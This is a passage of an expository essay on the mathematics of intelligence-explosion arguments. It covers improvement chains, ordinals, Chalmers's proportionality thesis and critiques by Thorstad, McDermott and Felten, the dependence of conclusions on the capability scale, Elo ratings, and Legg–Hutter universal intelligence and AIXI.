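The square of x(n) grows by slightly more than 2 per generation, so x(n) is roughly √(2n). The chain needs about 5,000 generations to pass 100 and about 500,000 to pass 1,000. At one generation a month, passing 100 would take more than four centuries. The minimum-gain condition guarantees only that the chain passes 100 within about 9,900 generations.

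With F(x) = x + e^(−x), the gains shrink much faster. Eventually e^(x(n)) grows by slightly more than 1 per generation, so x(n) is roughly the natural logarithm of n. Starting from 0, the chain passes 10 after about 22,000 generations and 20 after about 485 million. Each further unit of capability multiplies the total number of generations needed by about 2.7.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* tabulates the continuous versions. A growth rate of 1/A makes capability A grow like the square root of time t, a rate of e^(−A) makes it grow like the logarithm of t, and a rate of A^(−999) makes it grow like t^0.001. In the last case, doubling capability eventually takes 2^1000 (about 10^301) times as long as the process has already run, but capability still has no ceiling. All these speeds depend on the scale used to measure capability.

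### Chains that continue past a limit

A chain that converges to 1 goes through infinitely many generations, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, without reaching 1. *Ordinals* are numbers for positions in an ordered line, including positions after all of these. The first such position is ω (the Greek letter omega, which has nothing to do with matrices here). Then come ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, and after all of those, ω + ω. The ordinals are *well-ordered*, meaning that any non-empty collection of them has a first member. No position comes immediately before ω, because infinitely many whole numbers lie between any whole number and ω.

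*AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (Alexander, 2020) represents ordinals by computer programs that print other programs. A program that stops without printing anything represents 0. A program that prints that program represents 1, and a program that prints the program for 1 represents 2. A program that runs forever, printing the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on, represents ω. A program that prints only the program for ω represents ω + 1. In general, a program represents the smallest ordinal greater than those of all the programs it prints.

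A chain of AIs could continue past its limit if someone built a system there. Under the two-piece map that jumps at 1, a chain starting at 0 approaches 1 through generations 0, 1, 2 and so on. Generation ω would be a system at exactly 1. No earlier AI is its immediate predecessor, so we have to imagine a designer who sees where the whole series is heading and builds a system at its limit. Generation ω + 1 is then at 2, generation ω + 2 is at 3, and the chain passes any given level at some generation before ω + ω.

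Continuing past one limit doesn't always force unlimited growth, because much longer chains can still fit below 1. For example, the levels 0.25, 0.375, 0.4375 and so on approach 0.5, and the levels 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on can follow them. Together they form a chain of length ω + ω that never reaches 1.

The same is possible for any *countable* ordinal, meaning one whose earlier positions can be listed as first, second, third and so on, perhaps in a different order from the chain's. We give the systems weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in the order of this list, and set each system's capability to the total weight of the systems before it in the chain. Each system is more capable than the ones before it, because its total also includes their weights. All the weights add up to at most 1, and a system's own weight doesn't count towards its capability, so every capability is below 1. A chain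 can therefore pass through infinitely many limits, improving after each, and still have a ceiling.

But a rising chain of real numbers can't be uncountably long. The gap between each system's capability and the next contains a fraction, such as 3/8 or 701/1000. The gaps don't overlap, so no two contain the same fraction. Mathematicians can arrange all fractions in a single list, so there are only countably many gaps, and therefore countably many systems.

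This leads to a version of the continuity theorem that allows jumps. Suppose that F(x) > x at every level, and that whenever the chain reaches a limit position, it resumes from the least upper bound of all earlier levels. If the chain always stayed below some fixed level, it would always have a least upper bound to resume from and a better system to build next, so it could run through all the countable ordinals. This is impossible, because there are uncountably many countable ordinals and an increasing chain of levels can't have uncountably many steps. Improvability at every level therefore does force the chain past any fixed level, but this may take infinitely many generations, and an actual chain may never have that many.

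Ordinals can also measure capability itself. On this kind of scale, a chain of AIs at 0, 1, 2 and so on gains a full unit at every step but never reaches ω, so steady gains no longer guarantee that it passes every level. Alexander uses such a scale, which ranks an AI's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than all those it can recognise in the form of programs. He calls an AI truthful if everything it knows is true, and he proves that a truthful AI outranks any truthful AI it creates, if it knows the creation's code and knows that the creation is truthful. The creator can write a program that prints every ordinal program its creation would ever list. Because it knows the creation is truthful, it knows that all of them are genuine. It therefore recognises an ordinal at least as high as its creation's rank, so its own rank is higher.

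A line of AIs in which each creates the next in this way must end, because any falling sequence of ordinals is finite. Alexander's earlier paper, *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019), applies the argument to the intelligence explosion and finds that, under these assumptions, no system could design a more intelligent one. Alexander accepts that "mathematical-knowledge-level" might be a better name for what the scale measures, and that the later systems could be faster and better at solving problems. The result also depends on a single creator that knows all of the code. If two AIs build a third together and each keeps its part of the code secret from the other, the proof no longer applies, and the new system may outrank both.

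## The minimum-step reply and the dispute over proportional gains

A chain cannot level off if every gain is at least some fixed amount. Chalmers includes this condition in his definition of the chain, so a machine counts as the next member only if it beats its builder by at least that amount. The arithmetic is then sound, and the disagreement is about whether machines will keep producing successors that qualify.

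He argues that there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human, that this AI will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, his term for superintelligence. The chain of successors supports only the last step, which he calls the *amplification premise*.

### A fixed minimum step

Let AI(1) be the first AI+ and AI(0) its creator, which may be human. Let δ (delta) be the difference in intelligence between them. From then on, a system qualifies as AI(n+1) only if AI(n) created it and it exceeds AI(n) by at least δ. The argument for amplification has three premises, which can go by the names start, successor and sum:

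- Start: if there is AI+, there is an AI(1).
- Successor: if AI(n) exists, then AI(n+1) will exist too, unless some defeater stops AI(n) from using its abilities.
- Sum: if there is an AI(n) for every n, there will be superintelligence.

The start premise is true by definition. The successor premise then gives AI(2), AI(3) and so on by induction, and AI(n) is at least nδ more intelligent than AI(0). However small δ is, nδ eventually exceeds any given number. On the invented scale, with the best human designers at 100 and their machine at 110, δ is 10, so the chain reaches 10,000 by AI(990).

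Chalmers allows that someone might reject the sum premise and hold that no number of such steps adds up to superintelligence. On a scale of real numbers, enough such steps will pass any given level, but on Alexander's ordinal scale, steps of 1 never reach ω. Chalmers avoids the problem by treating δ as a ratio instead of a difference, and by defining superintelligence as a fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100 times.

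The successor premise rests on the proportionality thesis, which Chalmers calls the "most crucial assumption". In the form the argument needs, the thesis says that if AI(n) exceeds AI(n−1) by at least δ, then AI(n) can create a system at least δ above anything AI(n−1) can create. Since AI(n−1) created AI(n), it follows that AI(n) can create a system at least δ above itself.

Improvement by a fixed step can still be slow. The economist Robin Hanson objected that other trends, such as the Flynn effect, would also lead to superintelligence if they continued. In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers answered that the Flynn effect, a rise in IQ scores of about three points per decade, would add only 90 points in 300 years, while his own conclusion is about what happens within centuries.

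### The ratio version

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single measurable thing, so Chalmers restates the argument for any capacity that systems have to different degrees. Let G be a positive number that measures such a capacity, for example programming ability. For any system a, let G′(a) be the highest G among all the systems that a is able to create. G *strictly tracks* G′ if, whenever a has more G than b,

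G′(a)/G′(b) ≥ G(a)/G(b).

In other words, if one builder has 10% more programming ability than another, it can create a system with at least 10% more programming ability than any the other could create. Chalmers requires this only of systems "downstream" from us, meaning those we could reach through a chain of creations, each with a higher G than the last. He also requires that we can build something better than ourselves, so that G′(AI(0)) > G(AI(0)), where AI(0) now stands for us.

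Suppose we build such a system, AI(1), and let δ now be the ratio G(AI(1))/G(AI(0)), which is greater than 1. By strict tracking,

G′(AI(1)) ≥ δ × G′(AI(0)).

Since we built AI(1), our own G′ is at least G(AI(1)). Therefore

G′(AI(1)) ≥ δ × G(AI(1)),

and AI(1) can build an AI(2) with at least δ times its own G. AI(2) is then at least δ times as good as its builder, just as AI(1) was, so the same two steps apply to AI(2), and to every later system. In general,

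G(AI(n+1)) ≥ δ × G(AI(n)),

which makes G(AI(n)) at least δ^n times our own G.

Suppose each system builds the best successor it can, so that the improvement map F(x) gives the G′ of a system whose G is x. Rearranging the strict-tracking inequality shows that F(x)/x never falls as x rises, so the percentage gain never shrinks.

The chain that covers half of the remaining distance to 1 breaks this condition, because a builder at 0.5 produces a 50% improvement on itself and a builder at 0.75 only about 17%. The map F(x) = x + 1 also breaks it, since adding 1 is a 10% gain at level 10 and a 1% gain at level 100, yet this chain has no ceiling. Unlimited growth therefore does not require proportional gains, and refuting the proportionality thesis would not show that a ceiling exists.

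Strict tracking alone does not guarantee improvement. It holds for F(x) = x/2, where the ratio F(x)/x is always one half, so every machine builds a machine half as good as itself. The argument also needs a first machine that can build one better than itself.

### Forty-nine generations

Chalmers accepts that one might reasonably doubt the thesis "all the way to infinity", but points out that he needs it to hold only until the chain reaches superintelligence. A 100-fold rise takes log_δ 100 = ln 100 / ln δ generations. If each generation is 10% better than the last, δ is 1.1 and the formula gives 48.3, so the chain passes 100 times its starting level after 49 generations. Proportional gains could stop at that point without affecting the conclusion.

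A 100-fold rise takes 463 generations with gains of 1% per generation, but only 7 with doubling. Chalmers mentions 100 generations as an example of a limited range over which the thesis might hold. Over that range, a gain of 4.8% per generation would be enough for a 100-fold rise.

The thesis need not hold for every kind of AI either. It only has to hold for one type of system, whose members can always build a better member of the same type, provided people can build the first one. If one architecture gave proportional gains and all the others stopped improving, the argument would still work for that architecture.

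A further condition connects the growing capacity, G, to something people care about. Chalmers says that G *loosely tracks* another capacity H if, for every level of H, there is a level of G above which all the relevant systems exceed that level of H. H might be a particular kind of reasoning ability, and it can lag far behind G. If a 100-fold rise in H needs a 1,000-fold rise in G, and G grows 10% per generation, the chain needs 73 generations instead of the 49 it would need if H kept pace with G. If H has a ceiling, as the share of correct answers on an exam does, no rise in G will take H past it.

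Chalmers lists a weak connection between G and H among the obstacles to an intelligence explosion. For instance, he suggests that better designers may not be happier but may still be better at creating happy systems.

### Hall, Hawkins and McDermott

Hall had already denied in 2007 that a machine able to create its equal must be able to improve without limit. He was discussing what some AI researchers called the "bootstrap fallacy", the supposed mistake of believing that a machine could improve itself indefinitely. According to Hall, they based this view on decades of programs that learned for a while and then stalled. The best-known were Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which came closest to the kind of learning researchers wanted but still stalled.

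Hall accepts that the dictum is true of many particular programs but concludes that it isn't true of all possible ones, mainly because he sees no upper bound on what science as a whole can learn. One of his other arguments concerns evolution, which also searches for new structures. Each structure evolution finds enlarges the space it has to search next, so by the same reasoning it should have stalled at single-celled life. He infers that some technique keeps the search manageable as complexity grows, and that programmers might be able to adapt it. This suggests that a chain can get past the point where AM and Eurisko stopped, but it gives little indication of the size of the gains.

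Jeff Hawkins, the founder of Palm Computing, made a different objection in a survey of technologists for *IEEE Spectrum*'s 2008 special report *The Singularity*. He argued that a computer that could design computers that are faster than itself might speed up progress for a while. But it would not lead to infinitely fast computers, or even to computers faster than any that people could ever build, because there are limits to how big and fast computers can be. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion*, a collection of such arguments with short replies, quotes this objection at length. In the same survey response, Hawkins predicted machines more intelligent than humans, perhaps soon, but no runaway growth.

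The analogy is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a faster designer must mean endless increases in speed, and Chalmers also expects physics to impose a limit. But the analogy doesn't show how high that limit is, and *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* replies that physical limits easily allow enough intelligence to transform the solar system. Hawkins's stronger claim, that the machines would never pass what people could build, also assumes that people would eventually reach the same limits unaided, and Hall's chimpanzees are an example of builders who would not.

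The AI researcher Toby Walsh took a similar position to Hawkins. According to Yampolskiy's *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Walsh did not deny that AI could become superhuman, but doubted that this would lead to runaway exponential growth. Yampolskiy examined Walsh's six arguments and came to similar conclusions, though he thought a singularity more likely than Walsh did.

Drew McDermott, another AI researcher, wrote one of 26 commentaries on Chalmers's paper and disputed the arithmetic of the δ argument. As Chalmers quotes him, McDermott called the argument unsound because a series of increases, "each exponentially smaller than the previous one, will reach a limit". Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, which rules out such a series.

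### What the definition of δ settles

Suppose the gains are 10, 5, 2.5 and so on. The first machine is AI(1), and δ is 10. Its successor gains only 5, so it doesn't qualify as AI(2). The chain Chalmers defined therefore ends at AI(1), even though machines go on building better machines forever.

McDermott's series therefore makes the successor premise false. It does not affect the sum premise, because that premise concerns a chain with an AI(n) for every n. An argument with a false premise is unsound, so McDermott's word would be accurate if real AI behaved like his series. But Chalmers is right that the formal point alone gives no reason to reject the successor premise, because the possibility of such a series is no evidence that it will occur.

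The definition gives no reason to accept the successor premise either. Reserving the name AI(n+1) for machines that gain at least δ doesn't make any machine gain that much. A defender of the argument still has to show that large enough gains will continue, and a critic who expects them to shrink has to explain why.

McDermott did offer a reason, which was that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that his argument needs an extendible method only for the earlier step from AI to AI+. He calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction isn't extendible, for example, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. A small extension is enough to reach AI+, and after that he expects more intelligent systems to keep finding new methods. This answers an objection about any single method,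 but expecting new methods to keep coming is close to the proportionality thesis itself.

Chalmers also has a fallback argument that doesn't need a long chain of AIs building better AIs. Even if the best algorithms are only a little better than human thinking, machines could be far faster and more numerous than people. He imagines a being that does in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. He suggests it would be as far above us as we are above a dog, though not quite as far as we are above a mouse.

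He called it a "mild disappointment" that no commentator concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought the success of his arguments might largely depend on it.

### Three ways for the thesis to fail

Chalmers himself had listed three structural obstacles. One is that human intelligence may already be at or near the highest level possible. He finds this unlikely, because it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to come close to an upper bound.

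The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord proposed a different kind of limit, that ordinary computers can never create machines able to compute what no ordinary computer can. Chalmers answered that this would still leave plenty of room for improvement. If humans can compute no more than ordinary computers, then everything from a mouse to Einstein falls below Bringsjord's limit, and nothing shows that Einstein was close to it. Even with a limit on the type of computation, machines may therefore be able to improve far beyond us.

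Another obstacle is what Chalmers calls a failure of takeoff, in which better systems are possible but people are not intelligent enough to build them, so the chain never starts. He thinks people probably can build them, since they should be able to emulate physical systems such as brains and then improve on the emulations. Hall thinks the average person may fall just short of the necessary level. He wonders whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would only get a lot of work done, while one at 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially. He also thinks a takeoff needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, because individuals get stuck in their ways and a community can correct them.

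The last obstacle is diminishing returns, as in the series of 10%, 5% and 2.5% gains. The chain does start in this case, but F(x)/x falls as x rises.

Chalmers's point about leaping to distant designs gives a reason to think that designers won't get stuck at a local maximum. He admits that there might be regions of the space of possible designs that neither climbing nor leaping can reach, and compares them to inaccessible cardinals, infinite numbers so large that the usual operations of set theory can't build them from smaller ones. He still expects climbing and leaping together to go far beyond ordinary human abilities. But even if a better design is always within reach, it may be better by only a tiny amount. Hill-leaping supports the claim that gains continue, but the proportionality thesis also requires that they don't shrink in percentage terms.

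### Turing and the superteacher

Chalmers bases his view of the size of the gains mainly on a comparison between people. He suggests that Turing and an average human differ relatively little in their capacity to design things but enormously in what they design, since Turing designed a computer and the average human designs "nothing of importance". He expects a 10% increase in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase much larger than 10%.

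The comparison has the right form for strict tracking, which also relates the difference between two builders to the difference between their best products. But it doesn't show that either builder can make something better than itself, and Turing's computers were far less capable than Turing in most respects. It also gives no usable ratio, because if the average person's product scores close to zero, dividing by that score can make the advantage of Turing's product arbitrarily large.

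A teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion gave Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is a teacher whom we have taught to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is part of what teachers do, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The reasoning has the same form as Good's, but few people would expect the result.

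Chalmers considers three ways the parallel argument about teachers might fail. We may be unable to teach anyone to be a superteacher, which would be a failure of takeoff. A teacher who is 10% better than another may not produce pupils who are 10% better, so the proportionality thesis may fail even in ordinary cases. And returns may diminish as teachers approach the limits of the human brain. He notes that a defender of the intelligence explosion can argue that AI design differs in these respects.

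One possible difference is that a teacher has to work with the pupil's existing brain, while a designer can change the architecture or add hardware. If that is why the parody fails, the general form of Good's argument doesn't establish an AI explosion, and the case for one depends on how AI design works.

### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level. He challenges a thesis the earlier commentators had passed over, that intelligence will then grow rapidly for a long time.

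He first objects that the Turing example is local evidence for a global claim. It compares designers at a single moment, which doesn't show whether the same relation holds after many rounds of self-improvement. The timing also favours Chalmers, because the example comes from the beginning of computing, before researchers had made the easy discoveries. A chain that nearly doubles at first and then levels off, like the Beverton–Holt chain, would pass the same test early on.

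This is a strong objection to the example, though any evidence about future systems has to come from a limited range. Chalmers only has to defend proportional gains up to perhaps 100 times the human level, but a comparison between Turing and his contemporaries doesn't cover even that range.

Thorstad also argues that the example confuses intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't invent the computer. If so, Turing's success is evidence that design ability matters, though not that it grows in proportion to intelligence.

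Chalmers's ratio version could avoid this problem, because G can be design ability itself. But Thorstad thinks the Turing example then fails for two reasons. The computers Turing designed had no obvious ability to design anything, so they can't illustrate a large increase in the product's design ability. It also isn't clear that Turing's own design ability was only slightly above average, since his achievements suggest it was far above average.

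Thorstad's main positive reason for expecting gains to shrink is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting the fish back. The easy fish in shallow water are caught first, and those that remain are deeper and warier. He argues that better researchers don't remove the problem, because it comes from the ideas that remain rather than from the researchers. A modest decline in productivity per cycle would add up to a very large one over many cycles of self-improvement.

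What is falling is research productivity, by which Thorstad means the progress that a fixed amount of research input produces. In a chain of successors, the input grows because each generation brings more ability to the work than the last. The percentage gain shrinks if ability grows too slowly to make up for the harder problems.

Thorstad's own example of Moore's law shows that steady exponential growth can continue while research productivity falls. Productivity in semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, but transistor counts kept doubling about every two years because companies put in vastly more labour and capital. Thorstad regards this growth as unsustainable for chips. To grow the same way, a chain of AIs would need ever more inputs, either from its own improvements or from outside.

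He also argues from bottlenecks. Suppose a process takes 10 hours, one of which nobody can shorten. Making the other nine hours of work 9 times faster brings the total to 2 hours, and making them 900 times faster brings it to just over 1 hour, so the whole process can never run more than ten times as fast. This ceiling applies to the speed of a given process, and it limits capability only if no later generation finds a process that avoids the slow step.

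Thorstad holds that sustained growth of this kind is an extraordinary claim, that its defenders therefore need strong evidence, and that Chalmers's brief case for proportional gains doesn't provide it. He doesn't conclude that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He is persuasive on the Turing example, but his case for shrinking gains is less complete, because the fishing argument leaves out how much better the later fishers might be.

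### Davidson's reply

Forethought researcher Tom Davidson and a co-author answer recent philosophical criticisms of the singularity hypothesis in *Rebooting the Singularity*. They distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments in its favour and faces weaker objections, yet is nearly as worrying for AI safety. If they are right, refuting the strongest growth claims removes only a little of the reason for concern. Chalmers weakened his own thesis in a related way by restricting it to a finite number of generations.

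They also defend strong growth directly, with evidence about progress in machine learning and a mathematical model of the conditions for such growth. This is the kind of support Thorstad found missing from Chalmers's paper. Their defense focuses on how much research a whole population of AI systems can do rather than how intelligent a single designer is, so it doesn't depend on what made Turing different from other people.

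By default, the model assumes that the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software improvements. One critic objected that copies of the same AI would share its blind spots, so a thousand of them would be worth much less than a thousand different people. The critic added that large increases in compute had brought only modest increases in accuracy.

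The co-author replied that extra copies would work on different tasks in parallel, so accuracy on a single task is the wrong comparison. He asked readers to imagine copying one outstanding researcher instead of hiring more people. The copies could retrain and develop new ideas, while a company that keeps hiring has to take less and less talented people. This argument makes roughly proportional gains plausible for moderate numbers of copies, but it's less convincing for very large numbers, because retraining may not remove the blind spots that all the copies share.

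### How fast the gains would have to shrink

Neither side needs the proportionality thesis to be exactly true or badly false. Suppose that the first gain is 10% and that each later percentage gain is slightly smaller than the one before. If the gains shrink by 1% each time, they run 10%, 9.9%, 9.80% and so on. The thesis is then false from the second gain onward, and the chain has a ceiling, because the percentage gains have a finite sum. The height of the ceiling depends on how quickly they shrink:

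| Reduction in the percentage gain at each generation | Ceiling, as a multiple of the starting level |
|---|---|
| 0% | none |
| 1% | about 17,300 |
| 2% | about 130 |
| 3% | about 26 |
| 50% | about 1.2 |

If each gain is 1% smaller than the last, the chain passes 100 times its starting level after 65 generations, compared with 49 if the gains don't shrink. At 2% it takes 144 generations, and above about 2.1% the chain never reaches that level.

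So the thesis can fail at every step and Chalmers's conclusion can still hold, with AI reaching superintelligence by the 100-fold standard. But a rate of decline that looks almost as mild keeps AI from ever reaching that level. If gains shrink by 1% each generation, intelligence has risen by 20.9% after two generations. If they shrink by 3%, it has risen by 20.7%, but the ceiling in the 1% case is more than 600 times higher.

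## Why the answer depends on how capability is measured

All the percentage gains in this dispute depend on the numbers assigned to AI systems. Thorstad holds that a singularity hypothesis must first specify which quantity grows, and he chooses general intelligence. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that people could agree on which of any two systems is more intelligent and still not know what numbers to give them. Depending on the numbers, the measured intelligence of the same chain of AIs can grow without limit or stay below a ceiling.

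### One chain on two scales

Let x be capability on a scale that starts at 0 and has no upper limit, and define a new scale by

y = x/(1 + x).

Whenever x rises, y rises too, so the new scale keeps every ranking. But y is always below 1. A chain that gains one unit per generation on the old scale levels off on the new one:

| Generation | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.667 |
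| 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.990 |

The formula x = y/(1 − y) converts y back to x. If each generation covers half of the remaining distance to 1, the values of y are 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, and the formula turns them into 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on. Counting from 0, generation n is then at 2^n − 1, which grows without limit, although the AIs are the same.

Whether a chain converges therefore reflects only the choice of scale, unless the scale measures something meaningful in itself. The exponent of a matrix multiplication algorithm does, because it describes how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices. Someone could rescale the exponents so that the scores of successively better algorithms grew without limit, but if ω, the lower limit on these exponents, is 9/4, there would still be no algorithm with an exponent of 2.2.

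### What every scale agrees on

Some questions depend only on the ranking, such as whether any possible system outranks every generation of the chain. If one does, its score is an upper bound for the chain on any scale that gives every possible system a finite number.

The Beverton–Holt chain, which nearly doubles at first and then levels off at 100, shows why the scale has to cover every system. On the scale z = x/(100 − x), generation n scores exactly 2^n/99, so the chain doubles forever. But this scale has no number for a system at x = 100. If such a system is possible, its score is an upper bound for the chain on any scale that includes it and keeps the ranking.

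If no possible system ranks above every AI in the chain, then the chain eventually surpasses any given system. Its capability still has an upper limit on some scales that fit this ranking but not on others, and the ranking alone gives no basis for choosing between them.

The choice of scale also doesn't affect whether the chain passes a particular system or solves a particular task. A definition of superintelligence that names systems to beat or problems to solve therefore doesn't depend on the scale, but one that compares distances does. Suppose a mouse scores 1 and the most intelligent human scores 100. An AI as far beyond that human as the human is beyond the mouse would need to score 199 if distance means a difference, and 10,000 if it means a ratio.

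### Proportional gains and logarithms

Chalmers acknowledges that if his argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, perhaps a logarithmic one. Suppose a chain of AIs starts at the human level, scored as 100, and each generation scores 10% higher than the last. The score passes 100 times the human level after 49 generations. On a natural logarithmic scale, the chain starts at about 4.61 and each generation adds about 0.095. The first gain is then only about 2%, and later percentage gains are smaller still, so the proportionality thesis fails. The chain still passes 100 times its starting level on the logarithmic scale, but only after 4,784 generations, when the original score is above 10^200.

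Rescaling can also make the thesis true. On the scale 1/(1 − x), the chain 0, 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 becomes 1, 2, 4, 8. Each AI is now twice as good as its builder, so strict tracking holds. The formal argument's conclusion that the chain will pass 100 is correct on this scale, but 100 here is only 0.99 on the original scale.

In Chalmers's formal version, a measure of a capacity has to rank systems correctly, though he adds that one might also want its degrees to match degrees of the capacity. Strict tracking needs this extra requirement because it compares ratios. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that fit our intuitions well enough for the conclusion to mean what people take it to mean. This restriction is reasonable, but intuition may not tell us whether one AI is 10% or 2% more intelligent than another.

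Taking the logarithm of a capability measure changes how fast it grows, but not whether it grows without limit. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* calls two measures *similar* if, whenever either grows without bound, the other does too. Capability A and its logarithm are similar, even though exponential growth in A is only linear growth in log A. The measures x and x/(1 + x) are not similar. So whether a chain has a ceiling doesn't depend on choosing between a measure and its logarithm, but it may depend on the choice between other measures.

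Measures of capability can also differ because they cover different abilities. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. The paper suggests that effective compute could grow without bound while performance levelled off on tasks without such a check. An AI might then still fall short of people at some kinds of work.

### Mean time between failures

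Engineers often measure reliability by the *mean time between failures*, the average time a system runs before it makes a mistake. Suppose an AI attempts one task an hour and has a probability p of getting each one right, independently of the others. Its mean time between failures is then 1/(1 − p) hours, which is 10 hours at 90% accuracy, 100 hours at 99% and 1,000 hours at 99.9%.

The same series of AIs can level off on one measure and improve steadily on another. If successive AIs are right 99%, 99.5% and 99.75% of the time, their accuracy is levelling off, but the average number of answers per error doubles each time, from 100 to 200 to 400.

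At 100% accuracy, the mean time between failures is infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this to show that a measure of capability could become infinite by a finite date without anything impossible happening. The AI would have stopped making mistakes on the tasks being measured. The paper compares this to Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole, in which a quantity became infinite at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the choice of coordinates, unlike the one at the black hole's centre.

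If a perfectly reliable AI is possible, it ranks above every AI that sometimes makes mistakes. The mean time between failures can therefore grow without limit along a chain of fallible AIs without any of them matching the perfectly reliable one.

METR's time horizon is somewhat like a mean time between failures, according to the same paper. An AI with an infinite horizon could do tasks like those in METR's benchmark perfectly, however long they were. It could still lack creativity or the ability to learn from few examples, and other AIs might solve much harder computer problems with far less computing power.

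The turning point of a time-horizon curve also depends on the scale. The sigmoid that Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted stops accelerating in June 2025, but its logarithm slows down from the start and has no such turning point. Their predicted ceiling is more robust, because which tasks will stay too long for any model doesn't depend on the scale.

### Is progress in chess linear or exponential?

In 2018 the computer scientist Edward Felten used chess to argue against the idea of an intelligence explosion, on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. The ratings of chess programs had risen in nearly a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of the algorithms had grown exponentially. Felten saw this as a case of diminishing returns. He argued that if designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially more intelligent designers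 would bring only linear improvements, and there would be no explosion. He thought this very plausible, though he said we can't know for sure.

The ratings are Elo scores, which Felten calls the natural measure of chess skill. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* objects that one could equally well call this kind of progress exponential, because Elo is a logarithm. It comes from the Bradley–Terry model, in which every player has a strength s, and the odds that one player beats another are the ratio of their strengths. In symbols,

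Elo = 400 × log₁₀(s) + a constant.

A lead of 100 points means 1.78 times the strength, which gives a 64% chance of winning if we ignore draws. A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. Suppose, for example, that chess programs gain 50 points a year:

| Year | Elo lead over the first program | Strength relative to the first program | Chance of beating the first program |
|---|---|---|---|
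| 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 | 90.9% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 | 99.0% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Progress is linear when measured in Elo and exponential when measured in strength, while the chance of beating the first program approaches a ceiling of 100%. If the first program has strength 1, a program of strength s beats it with probability s/(1 + s), which is the same rescaling as before.

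Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale. Felten says computing power doubles every 18 months, which is about 40-fold growth in eight years. In the example, strength grows tenfold over that time, so returns diminish, though far less than they do in Elo. If capability were measured as the square of strength, it would grow 100-fold, faster than computing power, so returns would not diminish.

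For machine design, Felten supposes that intelligence I grows at a rate proportional to log(I). Intelligence then grows roughly like T log T over a time T, which is slow but has no ceiling. The equation treats a logarithmic score, like Elo, as the rate of improvement. If the rate were proportional to strength instead, and strength depended on I as it depends on computing power in the example, the rate would be proportional to about I^0.62 and I would grow roughly like T^2.7. We can't tell from the chess data which version is right for machine design, because being good at chess doesn't help a program build its successor.

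This objection applies less to Felten's comparison of computing with human health. He argues that repeated doublings of computing power have improved health only slowly. Health can be measured in years of life, which matter in themselves, so choosing another scale would not make this progress impressive.

Skill at chess has a limit. The game is finite, so perfect play exists, and no program can beat a perfect player over a match in which each plays both colours. We can't tell from a straight-line rise in Elo ratings how far programs are from that limit.

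### A measure with a built-in ceiling

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, proposed a measure for any agent, meaning any system that chooses actions and receives observations and rewards. An environment is whatever responds to the actions, such as a game. The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum covers every environment μ that a computer program can describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect in μ, and it is never more than 1. K(μ) is the environment's *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference machine. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

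If there were only three environments, with lengths of 1, 2 and 3 bits, their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent with expected rewards of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.2 in them would score 0.45 + 0.1 + 0.025 = 0.575. In the full measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter expect it to rank below a simple program that keeps track of which actions have earned rewards.

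The weights add up to at most 1, so no score can exceed 1. Every chain of improving agents therefore has a ceiling on this measure, but the ceiling follows from the definition and is not evidence about real AI.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, has the highest score. At each step it considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

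*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves by contradiction that no computer can run AIXI. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could use it to create an environment that would give no reward as long as the agent did what AIXI would do, and full reward forever once it did anything else. In that environment, AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from its usual behaviour. But it would always give some weight to the possibility that it was in this environment, so it would expect at least a fixed amount of reward from doing something else. Eventually that amount would be more than it expected from its usual behaviour. Since AIXI always takes the action with the highest expected reward, it would then have to do something other than what AIXI does, which is impossible.

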